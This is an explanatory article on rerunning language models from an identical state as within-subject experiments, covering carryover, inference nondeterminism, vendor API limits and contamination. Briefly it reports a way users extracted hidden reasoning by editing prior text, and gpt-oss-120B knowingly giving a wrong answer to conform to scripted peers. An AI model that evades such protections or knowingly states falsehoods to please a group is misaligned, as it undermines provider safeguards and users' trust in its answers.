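# Rerunning a language model from the same state: exact within-subject experiments and their limits

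## Testing one subject twice: people and language models

A within-subject design measures the same subject under every condition. In a between-subject design, each subject meets only one condition, and the experimenter compares groups. Psychologists, doctors and economists use both on people. Within-subject designs have always been riskier, because going through one condition changes a person before the next. Researchers now run the same kinds of experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots. With a model, unlike a person, the experimenter can give the same text again with one thing changed, and the earlier run does not affect the later one.

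In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small language models multiple-choice exam questions with and without an extra line: "My dog thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" The question, the order of the options and the option X stayed the same in both conditions, and X could be right or wrong. Two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, answered each question 500 times per condition, starting fresh each time. The hint had a large effect. If Qwen picked X in 20% of its runs without the hint, a hint with an average effect would raise that to about 73%.

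An experimenter can ask a person the question without the hint, then ask again a minute later and mention the dog. By then she remembers her first answer and may want to stick to it. She has also had longer to think, and is probably wondering why the experimenter mentioned a dog. Starting with the hint is no better, because she will still remember it when she hears the plain question. The experimenter could ask two different people, but one may know more than the other. Asking a person the same question 500 times is also impractical.

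### What the second measurement buys

The attraction of testing one person twice is that stable differences between people cancel. The economist John List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates this with an experiment on discrimination in the sports-card market, in which male and female buyers bargained with the same dealers. These are the offers from six of them, as List gives them:

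| Dealer | First buyer | Price for the man | Price for the woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | $105 | $125 | +$20 |
| 2 | man | $95 | $120 | +$25 |
| 3 | woman | $120 | $115 | −$5 |
| 4 | woman | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | man | $110 | $130 | +$20 |
| 6 | man | $130 | $130 | $0 |
| Mean | | $110 | $120 | +$10 |

If each dealer had met only the first buyer, the women's average would be $113.33 and the men's $111.67. The gap would be only $1.67 because of which dealers happened to meet a woman and which a man. Comparing both offers from every dealer gives the real gap, $10. The last column also shows that three of the six dealers charged the woman more and one charged her less, which a comparison of group averages cannot show.

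Testing each person twice can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Suppose a person's score is the sum of a stable part, which differs between people, and noise. Subtracting one of a person's scores from the other removes the stable part and leaves only the noise in both scores, whereas the difference between two people's scores also includes their stable parts. In one example, List sets the variance of the stable part at 0.045 and that of the noise at 0.02. The variance of the difference is then 0.04 within a person and 0.13 between strangers. A between-subject design therefore needs 3.25 times as many pairs of scores to match the precision. Each pair also requires two people instead of one, so the design needs 6.5 times as many people. This is within the range of four to eight times that List quotes from simulations of some cases.

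### What it risks

The risk is called carryover, the effect of an earlier condition, question or answer on a later measurement. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, classified the ways it happens. Practice is the most familiar. If people do a tracking task under quiet noise on Monday, louder noise on Tuesday and the loudest on Wednesday, they improve with practice, and the improvement looks like an effect of the louder noise. Fatigue makes later performance worse. Drugs can still be in the blood when the next test begins.

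It is harder to spot when a subject has guessed the hypothesis. In Greenwald's example, an experimenter keeps changing the lighting in the room where someone is working. A worker who sees only one level of lighting may pay it no attention, but one who sees several will notice the changes, form a view about how lighting is supposed to affect their work, and act on it.

An experiment by Uri Gneezy, which List retells, shows how much results can differ between the two designs. Participants judged a car salesman's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among people who saw only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Among people who saw both versions, 18% called the $250 lie very unfair, presumably because it looks milder next to the $1,000 one. Both figures are valid, but only the first measures how people judge the $250 lie on its own.

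Some researchers avoid these problems by recruiting enough people to test each one on a single sentence. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), each participant did two practice items, read one experimental sentence and answered one question about it. Ten people saw each sentence, which gave 5,380 data points, one per participant.

Greenwald thought a within-subject design was sometimes the better choice, despite its risks. A between-subject design also creates a context, because each subject meets only one condition, and that may be less like ordinary life than meeting a mixture. Newspaper readers see trustworthy and untrustworthy writers side by side on the opinion pages, so researchers studying how much credibility matters may do better to show each person both kinds. For a study of televised violence, he leaned towards a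 between-subject design, because a child still worked up by the first programme would spoil the test of the second. List, drawing on a 2012 discussion by Gary Charness and colleagues, advises researchers to decide case by case. But he would always test within subjects when they cannot tell that anything is varying, as with dealers who meet hundreds of customers a day.

### Washout and counterbalancing

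One of the two standard remedies for carryover is a washout period, a gap between conditions long enough for the effect of the first to fade. Drug trials can base its length on how fast the drug leaves the blood. List points out that economic experiments have no equivalent of a half-life to guide this choice. Experimenters also have no such guide to how long a subject will remember a hint.

Waiting between measurements also creates a problem, because circumstances can change in the meantime. List describes a study by Matthias Rodemeier in which purchases on a grocery website showed that shoppers would pay about €16 to offset a tonne of carbon dioxide. In a survey 10 to 11 months later, the same customers said they would pay €200 on average. The gap may well be due to the survey being hypothetical while the purchases were real. But opinions about the climate could also have shifted over those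 months, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

Counterbalancing means using several orders, so that each condition appears equally often in each position. With two conditions, half the subjects take them in one order and half in the other. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, so experimenters usually pick a balanced subset. Let τ be the true effect of the hint on how strongly people favour X. Let *a* be the boost that an earlier plain question gives to the hinted answer, and *b* the boost that an earlier hint gives to the plain answer. People who take the plain question first show a difference of τ + *a*, and people who take the hint first show τ − *b*. The average over both groups is τ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

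So the carryover cancels when *a* and *b* are equal, as they might be if only practice carried over. There is no reason to expect them to be equal with a hint. Suppose nothing carries over from the plain question and the hint carries over completely, so that *a* is zero and *b* equals τ. The balanced experiment then gives half the true effect. Greenwald makes the same objection, that the interference may not be equal in both directions. The experimenter can at least check whether the effect depends on the order. If it does, the first answers alone still make a sound between-subject experiment, but using only those discards half the data.

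Neither washout nor counterbalancing returns a person to their original state. Washout relies on forgetting, and some effects of the first condition don't fade. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of people who have learned deep breathing and may keep doing it without thinking, even when the experimenter tells them not to. Reversing the order doesn't help in this case, because nobody can serve as an untrained control after the training. Counterbalancing corrects a group average only under the right conditions, and each person in the group has still given the first answer before giving the second.

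### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians have a precise way to say what is missing. Write Y(u, hint) for the answer that person u would give with the hint, and Y(u, plain) for the answer the same person would give without it, scoring 1 for X and 0 for anything else. These are potential outcomes: results that a given unit would show under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. The causal effect of the hint on this person is the difference

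Y(u, hint) − Y(u, plain).

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) defined the fundamental problem of causal inference as the impossibility of observing the same unit's outcomes under both treatment and control. One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The student can't spend that same year on the other course, so nobody can observe the score it would have produced.

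One way around the problem is a between-subject design, which assigns people to conditions at random and uses the difference between the group averages to estimate the average effect in the population. This doesn't estimate the effect on each individual, and Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from one unit to another, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about.

The other way is to use the unit as its own control, which Holland says requires two assumptions. *Temporal stability* means that the response to a condition does not depend on when the experimenter applies it. *Causal transience* means that an earlier exposure, including its measurement, does not alter the later response. If both hold, the experimenter can apply the first condition, measure the response, apply the second, measure again and subtract. People do this informally when they flick a switch to see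 whether it controls a light. If the light has been flickering by itself, temporal stability fails and flicking the switch proves little. Holland adds that careful work can make these assumptions plausible but never certain.

In experiments on people, a longer gap between conditions makes the transience assumption more plausible, because carryover has time to fade, but it makes the stability assumption less plausible, because everything else has time to change. List also counts anticipation as a failure of transience, since a subject who knows what is coming may already behave differently in the first round.

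### What a language model carries from one run to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers that training has set, about two billion of them in a small model, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next token: instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and its own earlier output. From the weights and the context the model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

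pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Here xᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the experimenter sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. With only two possible tokens, whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperatures close to zero, it is drawn practically every time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which compares the practice of human experiments with published experiments on models, identifies temperature as a design choice that arises only with models. The random numbers behind the draws are the sampling noise, and they are why Guo and colleagues needed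 hundreds of runs. Each answer is a single draw, but the share of each option across 500 answers gives a rough estimate of its probability.

Guo and colleagues report the effect of the hint in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to that of its alternative. An answer with a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, one at 20% has −1.39, and one at 73% has about +1.0. The dog's hint raised the log-odds of X by 2.4 on average in Qwen and by 2.1 in Gemma. A rise of 2.4 always multiplies the odds by 11, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability: an answer at 20% gains 53 points, and one at 50% gains 42. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing questions, and the average shift in log-odds was roughly the same for answers that started anywhere between 10% and 90%. Guo and colleagues computed these figures by counting final answers. Their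 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the logits at the start of the reply would not have given the probability of X.

A run leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its text has no further influence unless someone supplies it again. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new message. Researchers who want a model to have the information a human participant would remember must therefore include it in the prompt. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), people took a four-question quiz and saw the right answer after each question. To match this, the researchers kept the earlier questions and correct answers in the model's prompt. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), human users were supposed to learn from one task to the next. A model in isolation had no information about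 the previous task, so the researchers continued the same conversation between two of the tasks.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this forgetting as a method. They asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude, and read the model's confidence in each option from the logits. Then they asked for a final answer, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". Most versions of the second prompt also contained advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. As Kumaran and colleagues point out, no one can record a person's first judgement and then remove the memory of it. Hiding the answer did not fully restore the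 model's starting state, though, because the second prompt still indicated that the model had answered before.

The usual hint experiment goes further and drops the first exchange. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a paired set-up in which the model answers the plain prompt and the hinted prompt separately, and neither prompt contains any trace of the other. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared plain and hinted answers to medical questions and found that hints towards a wrong answer flipped Claude's answer in 77% of cases, ChatGPT's in 72% and Gemini's in 82%. Doctors could not provide the same comparison, because each would have to see the case for the first time both with and without the hint. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), which uses models to make test data for causal methods, says, in Holland's terms, that a researcher can "observe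 both potential outcomes".

All of these designs depend on restoring the starting state, meaning everything that determines the output: weights, context, sampling settings, random numbers and the numerical details of the computation. A reset returns the model to a chosen starting state, usually by discarding the later context, and a rerun is a new run from that state, with or without a changed condition. If the starting state is restored exactly, both of Holland's assumptions hold by construction. The response cannot depend on when the experimenter asks, because the date of the run is not part of what determines the output. The first run cannot alter the later answer, because its text is absent from the second run's context, and the model cannot anticipate a condition that it has not read about. An experimenter studying a person has to assume all this and look for signs that it is false,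 whereas for a model it follows from how the program works, provided that repeating a computation gives the same numbers, which does not always happen on real hardware.

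## What a reset restores and what it leaves in place

Where a model runs determines how much of its starting state an experimenter can restore. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma and run it on their own machine. But many of the strongest models are available only through a company's chat app or its API, an interface that lets programs send text to the model and receive its replies.

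| Part | On the experimenter's own machine | Through a company's app or API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file, which stays the same until someone replaces it | The company holds them and gives each version a name |
| Context | The experimenter supplies all of it, apart from what the model writes | The experimenter supplies the messages; the company may add instructions and hide the model's reasoning |
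| Sampling settings | The experimenter chooses | The company decides which settings to accept |
| Random numbers | The experimenter sets a seed | The company draws them, and only some interfaces accept a seed |
| Numerical computation | The experimenter chooses the chip, the software and what else runs at the same time | The company chooses, and other customers' requests affect it |
| Stored memory | None, unless the experimenter adds it | Usually none in a plain API request; chat apps may keep notes about the user |

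A seed is a number from which a program generates a whole series of random numbers. The same seed always gives the same series.

The context is easy to get wrong because it includes text that the experimenter did not write. A chat app puts the company's instructions, which may include the date, before the user's first message. Some users have also saved standing instructions. If the model can search the web, a rerun a week later may have different pages in its context. The experimenter can avoid this by recording the search results from the first run and supplying the same text in the second. The list of tools that the model may use is also part of the context, and if it comes from an outside server, it can change even if the experimenter changes nothing.

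Memory in a chat app can bring back the carryover that a reset should remove, because the app may copy saved notes into the next context. If someone tries the dog's hint on Monday and the plain question on Tuesday from the same account, the app may have saved a note about the dog. Turning memory off or using the API avoids this, although APIs now store some things too. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, since November 2026 developers can keep a conversation with its Claude models on Anthropic's server and send only the new messages. Such a thread expires five minutes after its last request. A rerun has to start a new thread, or the old conversation will still be in the context.

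### Three grades of sameness

If two runs start from states that are identical to the bit, every number in the computation comes out exactly the same, and with the same random numbers the model writes the same text. An experimenter needs this repeatability to find out what a particular run would have produced if one word in the prompt had been different.

Often, two runs only need to have the same output probabilities. Each token has the same chance of coming next, but the software draws new random numbers, so the texts differ. Guo and colleagues relied on this kind of match when they collected 500 answers to each question. Small rounding differences barely change an average over hundreds of runs.

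Two runs that use the same model name or app may also differ because the company has changed something behind it. Some of Anthropic's older model names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", pointed to the most recent dated version of the model. If an experimenter runs the plain condition in June and the hinted one in September, an update in between could cause the difference in results. List's study of grocery shoppers had the same problem.

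### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

Differences between reruns begin with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In an example from Horace He, a program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the program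 gets 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together on a graphics chip, or GPU, which has many cores. If the batch is large enough to keep the cores busy, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. If some cores would otherwise be idle, the software may split one long sum between several cores and then add their partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

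The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Their requests don't affect the content of anyone else's request, but they can change the last digits of its logits. Horace He shows that these differences don't come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order when a model produces text, although that is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives bit-identical results. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also return the same answers, but a user can't arrange for everyone else to send the same requests again.

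*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways this happens. Serving software has several small GPU programs, called kernels, for the same calculation, and picks one according to batch size. Two kernels may round the same sum differently. The result also depends on how the text entered the context. If a model reads 100 tokens at once and then writes 50 more, the computer groups the numbers differently than if the model had read all 150 at once. So a model that rereads its own text may get slightly different logits from those it had while writing it.

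These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the two best tokens have logits of 2.000 and 2.001. At temperature 0, the software picks the second. If different rounding raises the first logit by 0.002, it picks the first instead. That token becomes part of the context, and everything the model writes after it may be different.

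He measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

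Temperature 0 can therefore make the problem worse. In the near-tie example, a shift of 0.002 reverses the choice at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it only lowers the probability of the second token from 50.025% to 49.975%. An experimenter who takes a single answer at temperature 0 may record a changed answer because of a shift they would not notice if they sampled many answers at temperature 1.

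### What exact repetition costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the batch. With He's first version, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from a small Qwen model took 55 seconds instead of 26, and a better kernel for one part of the model reduced that to 42. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's version slowed generation by 34.35% on average in its developers' early tests, compared with 61.5% for He's improved version.

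Tests in 2026 found larger slowdowns under heavier use. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed exact repetition. That request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. Xin and colleagues ran two larger models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the model, the software and the traffic.

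Several of these projects offer faster alternatives. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the batch from influencing which one the software picks, which cuts the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard. CoRun's scheduler pads the batches to a fixed shape. *BlockLock* (2026) protects only the requests that need it. A slowdown matters most to a company with many customers waiting, but a researcher with a few thousand short prompts and their own GPU can usually wait longer.

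The researcher has to switch the mode on. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page says that vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results by default, and that even with the right settings, results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version. Its *Batch Invariance* page says that the batch-invariant mode is still in beta and lists the models the developers have checked. SGLang's *Deterministic inference* page explains how to get repeatable answers above temperature 0 as well. Each request carries its own seed, so an experimenter can collect 500 different answers with 500 seeds and reproduce any of them later. Using the same seeds in both conditions of an experiment also makes some comparisons more precise.

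Xin and colleagues found that, in SGLang's mode, the output of a request with a fixed seed changed in all 20 tests when another request in the same batch used temperature 0 or top-p, a setting that restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. The output stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. An experimenter who relies on seeds in SGLang should not run jobs with different sampling settings at the same time.

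### What company interfaces expose

Companies can guarantee less than this, and some of the controls that researchers used on earlier models are no longer available. The strongest guarantee covers the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that each model ID refers to one fixed version for as long as the company offers it. But the software around the weights, including the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can still change, and Anthropic says that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Companies also retire models, after which outside researchers can no longer rerun experiments on them. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave its API on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's full name.

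A request may even run on different weights from those of the model the experimenter named. Developers can choose to have Anthropic send a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, when Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline it. In an experiment on sensitive questions, a change in wording could trigger the classifiers in only one condition, and the experimenter would then be comparing two models. Leaving the option off and counting the refusals is safer.

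OpenAI introduced a seed for its API in 2023, along with a "fingerprint" in each response that changed when the company updated its systems. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says only that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, a guide to using OpenAI's models through Microsoft, gives an example with three requests for a story about the beginning of the universe, each with a seed of 42. Two of the stories contain the sentence "Then, suddenly, a tiny point of light appeared" and differ from the next sentence on. OpenAI may be phasing out the seed. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* points out that the company has marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

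Experimenters also can't always set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related settings, and some values cause an error. OpenAI rejects a temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra* page for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many companies' models. Experimenters can still set the effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so researchers who compare models should set it themselves and report it.

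Token probabilities are harder to get as well. OpenAI has an option that returns the log probability of each token in a reply, which lets researchers read a model's confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did with open models. But support varies between models. According to the reseller CometAPI's page *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, OpenAI advises removing the request for alternative tokens' probabilities when moving to GPT-6 Astra. Without token probabilities, researchers have to estimate them by running each question many times and counting the answers.

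Some experiments use a prefilled reply, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for prefilled replies. It also doesn't return its raw reasoning. None of Anthropic's most capable models have done so since Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains. Developers can get a summary, but by default they get nothing readable. The reasoning comes back as an encrypted block, which they return with the next message so that the model can use it again.

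That block complicates experiments on conversations. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, it is valid only with exactly the same instructions, tools and earlier messages. Suppose a researcher saves a conversation of three turns and wants to change one word in the first while keeping the rest. The reasoning from the later turns no longer matches the messages before it, so the API either returns an error or, if the researcher has asked for this, drops the reasoning. If the API drops it, the edited conversation differs from the original in the missing reasoning as well as the changed word. The researcher can make the two versions comparable by dropping the reasoning from both, but then neither exactly matches the conversation that took place.

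Other teams face a similar difficulty when they try to replicate an experiment. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If researchers replay the published transcript from any other account, the API removes the reasoning and the model continues without it.

Anthropic introduced these rules to hinder distillation, the use of one model's output to train another without permission. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by editing the text before it. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses. The rule against editing covers all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

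For these reasons, researchers who want an exact rerun need an open-weight model on hardware they control. With a company's newest model, they can still compare averages over many runs, as long as nothing important changes during the experiment.

### Measuring the remaining noise with an A/A test

In an A/A test, the experimenter runs condition A twice and analyses the two sets of answers as if they came from different conditions. Any difference between them is noise, so the test shows how large the differences are when the experimenter changes nothing. An effect of the hint has to be distinguishable from this noise.

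Suppose a model picks X in 20% of its runs, and the experimenter collects two sets of 500 answers to the plain question. Chance alone will make the two percentages differ, by less than about five points in 95% of cases. A gap of 12 points would suggest that something besides the random draws had changed between the two sets. The average effect of the dog's hint at this starting point was 53 points, far more than chance would produce. If the experimenter collects only one answer per condition, two runs under identical conditions will disagree about X 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

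Xin and colleagues in effect ran an A/A test of server traffic. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, and finally all at once. With the standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The number of correct answers hardly moved, from 1,236 to 1,239 and 1,240, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A researcher studying averages could therefore ignore the noise here, but one counting changed answers could have found up to 33 of them, or 2.5%, without changing the question. Noise on this scale would matter little in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, where hints flipped more than 70% of answers, though it could account for most of an effect of two or three per cent.

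The way an experimenter scores the answers can also add noise. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined whether batching could change a model's decision to refuse a request. In one test, labels on safety questions changed in 0.51% of cases. But a check of 63 apparent changes found that the behaviour had really changed in only 17, and the corrected rate for the full set of questions was 0.16%. In a separate test of 55 changes, 22 happened again on standard vLLM and none did with batch invariance switched on, which is good evidence that batching caused those 22.

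An A/A test has to run under the same conditions as the real experiment. If the two identical sets run together at night and the hinted questions run at midday, the test will miss any effect of the heavier midday traffic. Experimenters can avoid this by mixing the requests from both plain sets and the hinted set and sending them during the same period. With a company's model, it also helps to repeat part of the plain condition at the end of the study. If those answers differ from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain, the company may have changed something.

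A test for exact repetition can be stricter. Xin and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the first 16 output tokens bit by bit, which also reveals changes too small to affect the text. Some of their checks repeated the same batch. Others changed which requests shared the batch, moved the tested request to a different position in it, or changed how much of the prompt the server had already processed. All of these tests measure only how much the answers vary when the prompt is unchanged. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can add more variation.

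### What training leaves in the weights

A reset restores the weights, and with them everything the model learned in training. The training text of a large model almost certainly includes textbooks and papers that describe famous psychology experiments and their results. A psychologist can turn away volunteers who have already read about an experiment, but a reset model starts every run with anything it learned about the experiment in training.

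The model's knowledge from training is present in both conditions, and no run adds to it, so it is not carryover. Holland's two assumptions still hold, and the difference between the conditions is a real effect of the changed text on that model, but how to interpret that effect is in doubt. An A/A test would not reveal this problem, because both sets of answers come from the same model with the same knowledge.

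In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants see three lines of clearly different lengths and choose the one that matches a fourth. Before they answer, several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer. About a third of participants go along with the group. A preprint from August 2026 reports a version for language models, in which a model reads wrong answers from five scripted peers before answering.

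A model may agree with the group for at least three reasons. It may have a general tendency to give in to social pressure. It may have identified the experiment and produced the behaviour it has learned is typical of a participant. Or it may be repeating response patterns it memorised from reports of the original study. Even an exact rerun from the same state cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three would produce the same wrong answer.

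The researchers tried to separate them by varying the instructions and the stimuli. In some runs they told the model it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and in others they presented the task as a routine perception exercise. In some runs they also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, so that the task kept its structure but looked unlike the textbook version.

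Without the label, the three models tested almost never followed the group, even with Asch's original lines. With the label, two Llama models still didn't, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B agreed with the wrong answer in 83.3% of trials. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group instead, so it had not simply misjudged the lines.

The result without the label is evidence against a general susceptibility to social pressure, at least on a task this easy. Simple repetition of the human results is also a poor explanation, since 83.3% is far above the human figure. The most natural explanation for gpt-oss-120B is that the label prompted it to act out the experiment. But the label contains the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as an instruction to conform. The researchers suggest testing this by labelling the task with the wrong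 experiment's name, but they have not yet done so. The models also showed no sign of recognising Asch's task from its structure alone, and if they did recognise it, that did not make them conform.

Memory of the original experiment may explain more of one Llama model's behaviour. When the instructions also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, and named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. Gpt-oss-120B's rate fell from 96.7% to 85.8%. We would expect Llama's drop if its behaviour depended on memory of that experiment, but the result is not conclusive. The Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when there was no group to follow, so the two tasks were not equally difficult for them.

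The same researchers found that knowledge of an experiment does not always produce the expected result. They tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The effect was practically zero whether or not the instructions named it. They also tested for the framing effect, in which people prefer a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. This effect appeared only when the instructions named it, and it was larger in an invented scenario (79 percentage points) than in the textbook one (62). If it came from memory of the textbook figures, it should have been larger in the textbook scenario, although each figure comes from a single scenario.

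Leaving out an experiment's name and inventing new material are sensible precautions, but researchers usually cannot check whether the training text contained something similar. Once published, their own work may also end up in the training text of later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model's training text may describe any experiment on language models published before then. For a newly invented task, researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight model whose training ended before they published.

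## What a rerun measures: distributions, shared randomness and single answers

An experimenter who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can restore its whole starting state, including the random numbers. If they then change the prompt, they can reuse those numbers for the second run or draw new ones. This choice doesn't change the average effect of the new prompt, but it affects how many runs the experiment needs and what the experimenter can conclude about a single answer.

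Suppose a model answers a question with one word, yes or no. With the plain prompt, the probability of yes is 0.5. When the prompt also mentions that the user's dog thinks the answer is yes, the probability is 0.6. In one run with this hint, the model answers yes.

The difference between the two probabilities, 0.1, is the effect of the hint on the model's output distribution. The experimenter can estimate it by running each prompt many times with new random numbers and subtracting one share of yes answers from the other. Alternatively, they can use coupled runs, pairing each hinted run with a plain run that uses the same sampling noise and counting how many answers flip. Someone looking at that one yes may also want to know whether the model would have answered no without the hint.

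The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies to language models. Association concerns patterns in data that nobody has manipulated, such as whether yes answers are more common in saved chats that mention a dog. Intervention concerns the effect of a change. The difference of 0.1 is at this level, because the experimenter adds the hint and collects new answers without needing to know what the model answered before. A counterfactual concerns an event that has already happened, such as what this particular run would have produced without the hint. To find out, the experimenter has to keep everything else about the run the same, including the noise behind the draw.

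*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented exchange about favourite colours. The model replies that its favourite is blue, the colour of the sea. Someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue from there. With new noise, it might thank the user for asking, whereas with the original noise it might add that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the pattern of the first reply. But new noise can change the ending even when "blue" stays in place, so a different ending from a single rerun with new noise is weak evidence that the edit had any effect.

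The same problem affects agents, programs in which a model takes a series of steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that redoing one step also redraws every later random step. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives a four-step example in which the first step has no influence on the result and the second largely decides it. The result is 1 in one particular run and 0.5 on average. If the experimenter redoes the first step of that run and uses new noise for the rest, the expected result falls from 1 to 0.5, exactly as it does if they redo the second. If the later steps keep their original noise, redoing the first changes nothing. An experimenter who prefers new noise can avoid the error by also collecting new runs of the unchanged version and comparing the two averages.

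### Why two probabilities do not determine the flips

The share of answers that flip in coupled runs depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. Suppose it draws one number *u* between 0 and 1 and chooses yes if *u* is below the probability of yes, which is 0.6 with the hint and 0.5 without it. If both runs use the same *u*, the answers differ only when *u* lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The hint therefore flips 10% of answers, all from no to yes.

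A different sampler might always start with the more probable word. With the hint, yes comes first and again covers the numbers up to 0.6. If the probability of yes without the hint is just under 0.5, no comes first and covers the numbers up to about 0.5, which leaves the higher ones for yes. The two runs then agree only when *u* lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so 90% of answers flip. This sampler changes how the two runs' answers are paired, but each prompt still gives yes as often as before.

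| Noise in the two runs | Yes in both | Yes only with hint | Yes only without hint | No in both | Share that flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same *u*, yes always first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Separate random numbers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Same *u*, more probable word first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

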